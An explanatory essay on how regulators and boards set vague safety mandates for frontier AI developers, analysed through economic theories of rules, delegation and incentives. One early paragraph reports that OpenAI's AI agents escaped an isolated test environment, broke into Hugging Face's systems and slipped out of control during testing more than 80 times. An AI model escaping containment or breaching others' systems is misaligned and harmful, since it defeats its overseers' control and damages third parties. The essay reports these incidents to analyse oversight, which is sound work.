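# How regulators and boards set and enforce vague mandates on AI developers' safety teams

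## Who sets safety duties for AI companies, and why the wording is loose

Lawmakers use the term "frontier developers" for the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislatures, law officers and the companies' own boards all give these developers safety duties. Much of the wording is vague, requiring "acceptable" risk, "adequate" safeguards or "sufficient" protections. The company then has to decide what those words mean for a particular model, often with a launch date already set. Most of that work falls to the safety team, the staff who test models, judge their risks, and advise on or decide about safeguards and release.

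The terms used here come from economics. A principal is the party that gives an instruction, an agent is the party that has to carry it out, and a mandate is an instruction that gives the agent a goal and some authority to pursue it. The agents here are people, teams and companies, while software that acts on its own is called an "AI agent". Most parties are both principals and agents. A company, for example, is the legislature's agent and its employees' principal. A mandate therefore passes down through several parties, and each can change what it means in practice.

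Suppose a board tells its safety team to approve a new model only if the risk is "acceptable", but nobody on the board has said what that means. The team has run most of its tests, and one result worries two of the testers but not the others. A competitor will launch a similar model next week, and the board doesn't meet again until after the launch.

The board wrote a standard, which means someone decides what it requires case by case, often after the act, as a court does when it decides whether a driver took "reasonable care". The team will find out what the board meant by "acceptable" when the board reacts to the decision. A rule would have set the requirement before anyone acted, for example by barring release if the model completes more than 5 of 100 listed dangerous tasks.

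### The chain from the legislature to the safety team

In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. According to the Center for Data Innovation, three states and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. A legislature can order almost anything the constitution allows, but it relies mostly on what companies publish and what witnesses choose to tell it, and it needs other officials to punish violations.

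In California the main such official is the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, who can investigate and sue but needs a judge to order a company to change. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His office accuses the company of testing advanced models without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

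California's case against OpenAI roughly shows what an attorney general can see and do. Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in October. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of AI agents during testing, a figure that came from OpenAI itself, as International Business Times UK noted in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state wants a court order, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to about $200,000 per defendant. On that count, the order and the loss of profits would hurt more than the penalties, though a court might well count violations differently.

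Federal officials have less authority. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, says that no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but developers may decline. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House still had not published its framework for these reviews in September, and that neither the government nor the developer has to release the results or say whether the company took part. Government testers may learn a lot about a model, but the arrangement gives them no power to impose penalties.

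Powers inside the company are more direct. A board can appoint and remove executives, and at OpenAI a committee of the parent foundation's board can require safeguards or halt a release. Directors rely on what managers and staff report to them. Executives set the launch date, the budget and the size of the safety team, and they can promote or dismiss its members. The team can usually make recommendations and sometimes block a release, but it cannot punish anyone. It sees the test results first, and people at each level above it know less about the model, though they mostly have more power to punish.

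Some of what the team does before a release is public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work), and external deployment to everyone else. A model has to pass a safety review to reach the next stage. In each review, staff judge whether the protections taken together are "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it can access. Their conclusions may go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee.

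That account is organized by stage rather than by day, so this description of an ordinary week is a reconstruction. Some staff test the model for dangerous skills. Others test whether the sandbox contains the model, or measure how reliably monitoring software catches bad behavior. Someone drafts the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The team then takes it to the review, where presumably at least one person is planning a launch.

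The time allowed for safety testing varies widely. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's testers were getting days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI maintained that it was still putting safety first, through automated tools and tests on near-final models. In September 2026, however, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quoted a statement from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain called the bar "extremely high" but, in the remarks AP carried, put no number on it. The standard stopped a release, but an outsider couldn't have predicted that from its wording and can't tell whether the next model will pass.

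### When rules are worth their cost

Lawyers have long debated when to write rules and when to write standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the work each requires. A rule takes more work to create because someone has to determine the right answer in advance. A standard takes less work to create but more to apply, because everyone who acts under it has to work out what it requires, and whoever judges the act has to work it out again. The better choice therefore depends largely on how often the situation comes up. Millions of people drive every day, so it makes sense to settle the speed limit once. For a situation that may arise twice in a decade, most of the effort of writing a rule would be wasted.

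Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 7 each time. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 7*n*, so the two are equal at *n* = 15. If five developers each release two models a year, the rule or standard is applied ten times a year. If the rule stays sound for three years, it costs 130 and the standard costs 220. If new capabilities make the rule useless after one year, it has cost 110 compared with 80 for the standard, and the legislature has to write a new one.

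The choice between rules and standards depends on how often the same question recurs, as well as on the number of companies. With few companies, a requirement is applied less often, which favors standards. But the same companies come back every few months with what looks like the same question (is this model safe to release?), which favors rules if it really is the same question. For frontier models it often isn't, because the next model may be able to do things that nobody thought to test for in the last one.

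Rules in this field also have to use a measurable proxy for danger, usually the amount of computing used in training. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, point out that computing is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and SB 53 sets one ten times higher, at 10^26, though both are meant to identify the most capable models. When careless drafting or new technology breaks the link between a proxy and its purpose, the rule stops working or does harm, which the Institute for Law & AI calls "governance misspecification".

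All of that favors standards, but Kaplow's other argument counts against them, and it may matter more for frontier AI. People are more likely to do what a law requires when they can easily find out beforehand what that is. If no court has yet ruled on what "adequate" safeguards are, even excellent lawyers can only guess what a judge will later decide. And if a developer releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, a later ruling does little for the people it harmed.

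The sensible response is probably to split the duty between specific rules and a broad standard. Rules work well for tasks that recur in much the same form whatever the newest model can do, such as publishing a safety framework, reporting an incident and letting an assessor into the building. A standard is hard to avoid for now when deciding whether a given model is too dangerous to release, because that question is new nearly every time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. One advantage of this proposal is that the same rules can apply repeatedly, because a company stays recognizably the same from year to year and its models do not.

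Schuett and colleagues also want loose wording at first, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and more rules as knowledge improves. Their "principles" are not quite the same as Kaplow's standards. They sort instructions by how specific they are, whereas Kaplow separated how detailed a law is from when someone gives it content. Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven stated assumptions, and they accept that someone who disputes those might reasonably want more rules.

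They assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, yet they also ask regulators to watch closely how developers comply. To reconcile the two, they assume that assessing a company's practices is easier than prescribing them, and they urge governments to build up capacity fast. That seems right, but if governments don't build that capacity, companies will be left to interpret their own mandates. This is a problem because another of the seven assumptions is that developers' incentives don't match the public interest.

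### Why principals choose loose words

The most defensible reason for loose wording is that lawmakers don't yet know which safety measures work. They may lock in the wrong ones if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. They see the law as partly a way to gather evidence, because companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, which later laws can draw on. But they list the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the questions California still has to settle.

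A related reason for loose wording is that AI companies know more than the legislators who regulate them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A legislator who wanted a precise limit on, say, help with biological weapons would have to ask the companies where to put it, so it is simpler to require "appropriate" practices. Hatheway draws the opposite lesson, that real enforcement is missing if the only competent examiners work for the companies being examined. Both points hold. The companies' expertise is a good reason to let them choose their methods, but not to let them judge the results.

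Politics also plays some part, though how much is hard to say. Vague wording generally helps a coalition because people who disagree can all vote for it. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have put safety and testing obligations on developers of large models, and set up a working group instead. SB 53 became law the next year, as the law firm Jenner & Block recounts in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The sequence looks like a bargain, but it doesn't prove that bargaining loosened the wording. The concession is easier to see at the federal level, though it concerned compulsion more than wording. President Trump called off a first signing of his testing order, saying he didn't want to slow innovation, and the order he later signed requests testing but doesn't require it.

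The least comfortable reason for loose wording comes from research on courts, which suggests that judges may be vague because they expect defiance and want to hide it. Earlier studies had found that governments are less likely to carry out vague judicial opinions than clear ones, so it was odd that judges wrote vague ones. *The Value of Vagueness* (Staton and Vanberg, 2008) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why they do. In some conditions, judges are vague for the reason legislatures give agencies discretion, which is that they aren't sure which policy will work. In others, they use vagueness to hide the defiance they expect. If a court orders a government to close a prison by June and the prison is still open in July, everyone can see that the court was powerless. If the court asked for "reasonable progress", nobody can be sure that anyone disobeyed. But the court also gives up the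 public pressure that a clear order would have put on the government.

The model is about judges, so applying it to AI is a guess, though not a wild one. A state that depends on AI companies for investment and tax revenue might not want to find out publicly whether they would obey a hard limit, and a board might feel the same about a chief executive.

Any of these motives could explain the instruction in the invented case, and the safety team cannot tell which does. If the directors wrote "acceptable" because they trust the team's knowledge, they want its honest judgment, even if that means missing the competitor's date. If half of them wanted speed and half wanted caution, they had no shared intention for the team to discover. If they doubted that the chief executive would respect a firm limit, they may not want to be consulted if the team says no next week.

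## What economic theory says about leaving instructions incomplete

The directors in the invented case could have written a longer instruction that listed the tests to run, the scores that count as passing, and what to do if the testers disagree. Sooner or later, though, a new AI model would have raised a situation the list didn't cover. Economists call an agreement that doesn't cover every situation an incomplete contract. Their theory helps a board work out who should decide what "acceptable" means and how much freedom to give them, but it doesn't supply the definition.

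### Who decides when the contract doesn't

Writing down what each party must do in every possible situation is expensive and often impossible. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, therefore divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights of control, which cover everything else and belong to whoever owns the asset. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention another run, so the printer, who owns the press, decides whether to do it.

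Some gaps remain even when everyone involved can see what happened. A fact is verifiable if an outsider such as a court can establish it, and many facts inside a company are visible to colleagues but not verifiable. In the model, each manager can observe how much effort the other has made, but a court can't, so no contract can reward that effort directly. Safety work has the same problem. Colleagues usually know whether a tester investigated a strange result or just reran the test hoping it would go away, but a judge would see a completed report either way. A board can therefore enforce a requirement to file the report, but would struggle to enforce a requirement to use good judgment.

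Ownership matters because it changes how hard people work before the gains are divided. Suppose the publisher could spend 30 on publicity that would make a second print run worth 50. If the printer owns the press and the two split the 50 equally, the publisher gets 25 and loses 5, so it doesn't buy the publicity, even though the publicity is worth more than it costs. If the publisher owned the press, it would keep the whole 50 and buy the publicity, but the printer, now an employee, would have less reason to improve the press. Neither arrangement gives both of them the right incentive, so the better one gives control to the party whose effort matters more. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart says that residual control, like any other good, has a best allocation, sometimes to one owner and sometimes to several.

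Unlike a contract, a safety statute can be changed by the legislature without the company's consent. Until that happens, gaps in the statute work much as gaps in a contract do. The developer owns the model and usually controls the computers it runs on, so by default it decides whatever the statute leaves open, whether or not any legislator wanted that. A law or a charter can give a particular right to someone else, as with the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release.

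The publisher's problem has a rough parallel inside the company. A tester who spends three months building a better test for dangerous skills gains little if executives can ignore the result. If they often do, fewer people will build such tests.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board with the right to halt a release has formal authority. If its directors know too little to judge when to use that right, they will approve what the managers propose, which leaves real authority with the managers.

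In their model, a board and its managers choose one project or none. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering and all the others do harm. The board and the managers each have a favorite among the two, but they have to spend effort to find out which it is. The symbols are as follows:

- *B* is what the board gains from its favorite project, and *b* is what the managers gain from theirs.
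- α is the chance that both sides have the same favorite. If they don't, the managers' favorite is worth nothing to the board.
- *E* is the probability that the board learns which project is which, and *e* is the probability that the managers do.
- g_P(E) and g_A(e) are the costs of that effort to the board and the managers. A prime mark, as in g_P′, means the cost of a little more effort.

If the board learns the answer, it picks its own favorite. If only the managers learn it, they propose theirs and the board agrees, because a chance α of getting *B* is better than nothing. If nobody learns anything, no project goes ahead. Each side increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

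(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The left side of the first condition is what the board gains by knowing the answer, compared with approving any proposal it receives. The left side of the second is what the managers gain by knowing it. They can use that knowledge to get their own way only when the board is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − *E*.

Suppose *B* and *b* both equal 1, α is 0.5, and the costs are *kE*²/2 for the board and *e*²/2 for the managers. A higher *k* means the board finds it harder to learn things. With *k* = 2, the conditions give *E* = 0.33 and *e* = 0.67, and the managers' proposal goes through 44 percent of the time. A part-time board with little technical help might have *k* = 5, which gives *E* = 0.11 and *e* = 0.89, and the proposal then goes through 79 percent of the time. The board can still overrule the managers, so its formal authority is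 the same, but most of the real authority has moved to them.

Surprisingly, the board's expected gain, after subtracting the burden of its own effort, rises from 0.444 to 0.475, because managers who expect less interference look harder for a good project. If the board gave up its right to overrule them altogether, its gain would rise to 0.5. The managers always learn the answer in that case, an extreme result that comes from assuming that effort is only a small burden for them. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that the best organization in their model always gives a superior more subordinates than would be worthwhile if the subordinates' effort stayed the same, because a superior who is too busy to interfere can credibly promise not to.

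This depends heavily on α, the probability that the board and managers share a favorite. If α is 0.1, making the board busier by raising *k* from 2 to 5 cuts its gain from 0.277 to 0.166, and giving up authority altogether cuts it to 0.1. With these cost curves, the busier board does better only when α is above about 0.4. Whether a distracted board is harmless therefore depends on how closely managers' goals match the board's, which is usually disputed in AI safety.

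How closely a board should check also depends on the kind of work it is overseeing. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases where everyone knows beforehand what misconduct looks like, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. In those cases, closer checking simply makes people behave better. A safety team does both kinds of work. Thinking of a danger that nobody has tested for takes initiative, which heavy supervision may discourage. Running the tests the company promised to run, and reporting the results accurately, doesn't take that kind of initiative, so a board has little to lose by checking this work closely.

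The managers may also keep the board uninformed on purpose. Suppose they have early information that would make it easier for the board to investigate. They gain from sharing it only if the board's choice is worth more to them, on average, than the chance of getting their own. In the example with *k* = 2, the board's choice is worth 0.5 to the managers and an uninformed board is worth 0.67, so they withhold the information. They would have no reason to do this if the board could not overrule them. A board that can veto people who disagree with it should therefore expect to hear less from them, and may need its own source of facts.

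#### Deciding under a deadline

A short deadline shifts real authority in the same direction. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can investigate a proposal before approving it, but who loses earnings while she waits. The product earns money only until a rival replaces it. Suppose that α is 0.5, so that an unchecked proposal earns half of full earnings on average, and that each week of checking gives her a 10 percent chance of learning the right answer. Another week of checking costs her half of one week's full earnings, but brings a 10 percent chance of earning the other half in every week that remains. If she values all weeks equally, the cost and the expected gain are equal when ten weeks remain. She is therefore willing to check for up to 16 weeks if the rival is 26 weeks away, but approves the proposal without checking if the rival is eight weeks away.

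If α were 0.1, she would keep checking until about one week was left. The less she trusts the people making the proposal, the less she should let a deadline hurry her. Managers who want something she would reject may also have a reason to propose it late. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that a superior might respond by giving late proposals more attention.

All of this assumes that the worst result of a careless approval is a mediocre project. An uninformed board approves the managers' favorite because, on average, it's better than doing nothing. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, the average result could easily be worse than doing nothing, and if it is, an uninformed board should refuse. Aghion and Tirole mention a variation in which one of the plausible projects would harm the board. If the managers have evidence that the board can check, the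 board can withhold approval until they have ruled out the harmful project, without having to find the best one itself. A safety case serves roughly this purpose, though only if the directors, or someone working for them, can check the evidence in it.

### Freedom below a cap

A board can also limit the choices available to its managers and let them pick among what remains. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this arrangement in the 1980s, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out the standard example. If the agent is an AI company, a release can range from 0 (nobody gets the model) to 1 (everyone gets all of it). The right level, called the state, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Only the company can see the state, not the regulator, but the company always wants to exceed it by an amount *b*, its bias. The regulator's loss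 is the square of the distance between the actual release and the right level, so big mistakes count for much more than small ones.

Suppose a company with full discretion always goes too far by *b* = 0.2. If the regulator allows no discretion, it should fix the release at 0.5, and its expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If it allows full discretion, the loss is 0.2², or 0.040. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) derives the best mandate, which lets the company choose freely up to a cap of 1 − *b*, here 0.8. The expected loss is then *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, or 0.029.

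The cap works because it is the level the regulator would choose if it knew the company had reached the cap. A company that wants to release at 0.8 or more must have seen a state of at least 0.6, so the right level is between 0.6 and 1. The regulator would choose the middle of that range, which is 0.8. Below the cap, the company still chooses a higher level than the regulator would, but it also responds to facts that the regulator can't see. The table shows how the best cap and the expected losses change with the company's bias.

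| Company's bias | Best cap | Loss with no discretion | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A company with a small bias hardly needs a cap. At a bias of 0.3, giving the company full discretion does more harm than letting an uninformed regulator decide, but a cap still lets the regulator benefit from the company's knowledge. At 0.5, the cap is so low that the company always chooses it, which leaves the company no discretion.

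This is a fairly good argument for combining a hard limit with judgment beneath it, which is how many developers' thresholds are meant to work. It doesn't depend on every state being equally likely. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that allowing a continuous range of choices is best under broader conditions, which hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Companies may not welcome such arrangements. Melumad and Shibano found that when the two sides disagree enough, a system for drawing on the informed party's knowledge helps the decision maker and hurts the informed party. A company's objection to a scheme is therefore weak evidence that the scheme won't work.

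Sometimes the regulator should forbid intermediate levels of release as well as the highest ones. Suppose a model is either safe for full release (1) or unsafe for any release (0), and the company's bias is again 0.2. If the regulator allows only 0 or 1, a company with an unsafe model releases nothing, because its preferred level, 0.2, is closer to 0 than to 1. With a safe model it chooses 1. The regulator wants the same choice in each case. But if the regulator also allows a "limited release" at 0.2, the company will choose that for every unsafe model.

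Anesi and Seidmann compare this to a jury that might settle on a lesser charge when it can't agree on a murder conviction. The judge tells jurors to convict on the lesser charge only if they believe the defendant committed that offense. As the number of possible states grows, the gaps between permitted choices shrink and the best mandate approaches the simple cap.

Leaving a gap in the permitted choices has another benefit if the company has to work to learn the facts. In a model by the economists Ball and Gao (2024), removing some of the permitted choices makes being uninformed worse for the agent, because an agent who hasn't investigated can no longer pick a safe compromise. A team that can always approve a release "with additional monitoring" may not feel much need to find out whether the model is dangerous. If it has to say yes or no, it has more reason to run the tests.

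### Promises not to overrule

So far the regulator or board could commit to leaving some decisions alone, but that may be impossible inside a company. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. The boss can still promise not to interfere, but the subordinate has to rely on the boss's interest in keeping the promise. Economists call this a relational contract, and it lasts only while the future value of keeping it is greater than the gain from breaking it.

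The earlier example shows how fragile such a promise can be. With *k* = 2, the board gained 0.5 from each decision if it never overruled its managers and 0.444 if it kept the right to do so, so keeping the promise is worth 0.056 per decision. Now suppose the board learns that the managers' choice is worth nothing to it and that the alternative is worth 1. If it overrules them, they will never believe the promise again. If the board values each decision at a fraction δ of the one before it, the future value of keeping the promise is 0.056 × δ/(1 − δ). That exceeds the 1 it would gain by overruling them only when δ is above about 0.95. A board that is even slightly impatient, or that doubts the company will be making the same kind of decision in a few years, will overrule its managers.

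In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) ask what a superior can promise when she always keeps the legal right to decide and deals with a series of biased subordinates. In their model, complete freedom is never the best promise. When the bias is small, the best promise usually resembles a cap, where she approves proposals up to a certain size and decides the larger ones herself. Aghion and Tirole similarly describe a superior who builds a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Such promises are easier to keep because the superior doesn't have to stand aside when she has most to lose.

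Suppose executives promise to respect a safety team's objections to a release. They benefit from keeping their word, because staff who expect a hearing speak up sooner. If this benefit is worth 1 per release and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the benefit from all future releases is worth 9 today. The executives will then accept a delay that costs 5, but not one that costs 50. Delaying a more valuable release costs more, so the promise holds for minor releases but fails for the most valuable one, which is quite likely to be the most capable model and the one the team most needs to be able to stop.

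Making the safety team's veto a formal right would help, if that's possible. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, describe delegation inside organizations as necessarily informal, but Aghion and Tirole allow that a contract, a corporate charter or the law may give a subordinate the right to make particular decisions. The disagreement is mostly about who would enforce the right. A veto that only the chief executive can enforce is a promise, but if a court, a regulator or an independent director can also enforce it, the chief executive needs someone else's consent to break it, so the size of the launch matters less.

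### Where the assumptions fail for frontier AI

In these models, someone eventually learns the facts. Grossman and Hart assume that the important choices become clear once a situation arises, that both parties know the same things about it, and that they can renegotiate at no cost. Under these assumptions, a gap in the contract affects how much effort the parties make beforehand, but they still make the best available decision later. In the invented case, the situation has arisen and the testers still disagree about the facts. Renegotiation wouldn't settle that disagreement, even if the board could meet before the launch.

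The cap has a similar weakness, since a regulator has to know the range of possible states and the company's bias to set it well. If the regulator sets the cap at 0.6 when the best cap is 0.8, its expected loss is 0.040, the same as with full discretion. If it sets the cap at 1, the loss is 0.035, and it loses about half of the benefit of the best cap. The regulator also needs to measure how far a release goes in a way that a court would accept, and often it can measure only a proxy.

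Renegotiation can also harm people who have no part in it. A publisher and a printer who agree on a new print run bear nearly all the consequences themselves, but when a developer and its board, or a developer and a state that wants its tax revenue, agree to relax a safeguard, much of the risk falls on others. The agreement can therefore be bad overall even if it suits both parties.

Incomplete instructions are a bigger problem when harm is irreversible. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which managers start a project without permission and the superior stops it later if continuing would cause a greater loss than stopping. This can work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw it. It doesn't work once other people have downloaded copies, or after someone has used the model to do serious damage. In those cases the right to decide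 afterward is almost useless, so the superior has to decide before the release.

The cap model also assumes that releasing too much is exactly as bad as releasing too little by the same amount. If releasing too much is instead ten times as bad, and the company's bias stays at 0.2, the best cap drops from 0.8 to 0.37. The regulator's expected loss is 0.178 with that cap, 0.192 if the regulator fixes one level for every model, and 0.400 if the company has full discretion. Giving the company freedom below the cap therefore cuts the loss by only about 7 percent compared with fixing the level, down from 65 percent in the original example. If releasing too much is more than 16 times as bad, the regulator should allow no freedom at all.

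The exact figures come from a very simple model, but the direction of the result is probably right. Discretion is valuable because companies know more than regulators, and that knowledge is worth less to the public when a biased decision could do far more damage than an overly cautious one. So the case for letting companies use their judgment beneath a limit is good for ordinary product risks and much weaker for catastrophic ones. But regulators also know least about where to set the limit for catastrophic risks.

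Most of these models have one principal, but a frontier developer has several. Even if they all want the same thing, each may leave the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole show this for principals who share the benefit of a good decision equally. In the example with *k* = 2, a single board learned the right answer 33 percent of the time. If two boards shared the benefit and investigated separately, at least one of them would learn it only 25 percent of the time. The result can reverse if a little investigation takes each principal little effort but a lot takes a great deal, because adding principals then increases the total amount of investigation.

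When principals want different things and each can veto a decision, a veto is more likely, and each has more reason to investigate for itself. If they must decide jointly, the agent may be able to play them off against each other. A developer could tell its board that a regulator has already reviewed a model, and tell the regulator that the board has approved it, when neither has looked closely. Adding an overseer therefore improves safety most reliably when the law also specifies what each overseer must examine and gives it independent access to the evidence.

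## How rewards for speed affect work on safety

Staff respond to what their employer pays and promotes them for, as well as to the mandate. In the invented case, everyone at the company will know whether the new model came out before the competitor's, but few people will know whether the two worried testers investigated their result properly. If the company rewards what it can see, people will put more of their time into the launch, even if nobody tells them to spend less time on safety.

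*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard analysis of this problem. One of its examples is a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while critics preferred a fixed wage because they thought teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the paper's model, the critics can be right even if the scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

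### Two tasks in one working week

In the model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks. Her employer can't see the effort, only a measure of the results, which also depends on luck. Her pay is linear, meaning she gets a salary plus a fixed amount for each unit of measured result. She works on each task until the extra pay for a little more effort no longer outweighs the burden of making it.

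Take a simplified case with two tasks, speed and safety, where *t*₁ is her effort on speed and *t*₂ is her effort on safety. Her personal cost of effort is:

½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) + γ*t*₁*t*₂

The symbol γ measures how much the tasks compete. When it is positive, work on one task leaves her with less time and energy for the other. If each unit of effort earns her α₁ for speed and α₂ for safety, she chooses:

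*t*₁ = (α₁ − γα₂)/(1 − γ²)

*t*₂ = (α₂ − γα₁)/(1 − γ²)

If either formula gives a negative number, she drops that task and works only on the other.

Suppose γ is 0.5, the reward for speed is 1 and the reward for safety is 0.5. She puts an effort of 1 into speed and none into safety, even though safety work is rewarded. If the company cuts the speed reward to 0.6 and leaves the safety reward unchanged, her safety effort rises to 0.27, but her speed effort falls by more than half, to 0.47. The table shows how the result depends on the speed reward and on how strongly the tasks compete, with the safety reward fixed at 0.5.

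| Reward for speed | Speed effort, γ = 0.5 | Safety effort, γ = 0.5 | Speed effort, γ = 0.9 | Safety effort, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

With γ at 0.5, the employee does some of both tasks if the speed reward is between 0.25 and 1. With γ at 0.9, she does both only if the reward is between 0.45 and about 0.56, and a company is unlikely to set a reward in such a narrow range. The tasks probably compete most just before a launch, when spending a day on a strange test result may delay the launch by a day.

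Work on safety can also help with speed. For example, good automated tests may make both jobs easier for the engineer who builds them, in which case γ is negative. If γ is −0.5, cutting the speed reward from 1 to 0.6 lowers safety effort from 1.33 to 1.07. Before weakening a reward for speed, a company therefore needs to know which safety work takes time away from the launch and which helps people finish sooner.

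### How large the reward for speed should be

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rewards for any number of tasks from one formula:

α = (I + *r*[*C*ᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹*B*′

- α is the list of rewards, one for each task.
- *B*′ lists what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer.
- *r* is how much the employee dislikes risk.
- Σ describes the noise in the measures, meaning how far luck moves each one and whether they move together.
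- [*C*ᵢⱼ] describes how effort on one task changes the cost of a little more effort on that task or another.
- I is the identity matrix, which does the job of the number 1 when there are several tasks.

With a single task, the formula becomes α = *B*′/(1 + *rC*″σ²), where σ² is the noise in the measure and *C*″ is how fast the cost of extra effort rises. If the measure had no noise, the employer would pay the employee the full value of her extra effort. Noise makes her pay depend partly on luck, and she needs a higher salary to accept that risk, so the noisier the measure, the smaller the reward should be. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the same result can arise without risk aversion, when employees waste effort manipulating the measure.

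The formula changes in an important way if the company can measure speed but can't measure safety at all. The best reward for speed is then:

α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)/[1 + *r*σ₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

The numerator is the value of a little more speed minus the value of the safety work it displaces. The denominator again reflects the burden of making pay depend on luck. In the simplified case, *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ equals γ, so each extra unit of speed effort displaces γ units of safety effort.

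Suppose that each extra unit of speed effort is worth 1, that *r*σ₁² is also 1, and that employees would do some of both tasks without a bonus. If the tasks didn't compete, the best speed reward would be 0.5. If γ is 0.5, the best reward falls to 0.29 when safety effort is worth as much as speed effort, and to zero when it is worth twice as much. If safety effort is worth more than that, the company would want to charge staff for working fast. This is rarely practical because employees can always avoid the charge by working slowly, so zero is usually the lowest sensible reward.

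A fixed wage is also best in a more extreme case, where an hour on either task is equally tiring and the unmeasured task is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a contractor offered such a bonus would put all his effort into finishing on time. Commercial builders do get these bonuses, because their customers can specify and check the quality of the work. A bonus for launching on time may likewise be harmless for a routine software update, whose faults are easy to test for, but dangerous for a new frontier model.

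Under the model's assumptions, the contractor on a fixed wage still works, because people like working up to a point. Within that limit, they are willing to divide their time as their employer asks. A manager with staff on flat salaries can therefore ask them to spend half the week on safety and expect them to do it. Once she adds a bonus for speed, they have a financial reason to spend less time on safety than she asked.

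### Why companies set up separate safety teams

A company that wants to keep strong rewards for speed can assign fast development and safety work to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom study how to divide many small tasks between two equally able employees. They conclude that only one person should be responsible for each task, and that one employee should get the tasks that are easiest to measure while the other gets the rest. The first employee should have strong rewards for results, while the second should have weaker rewards and, in their model, a lighter workload.

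This is a fairly good description of a product team with launch targets and a safety team on flat salaries. A lighter workload for the safety team can make sense because its members need time to follow up unexpected results.

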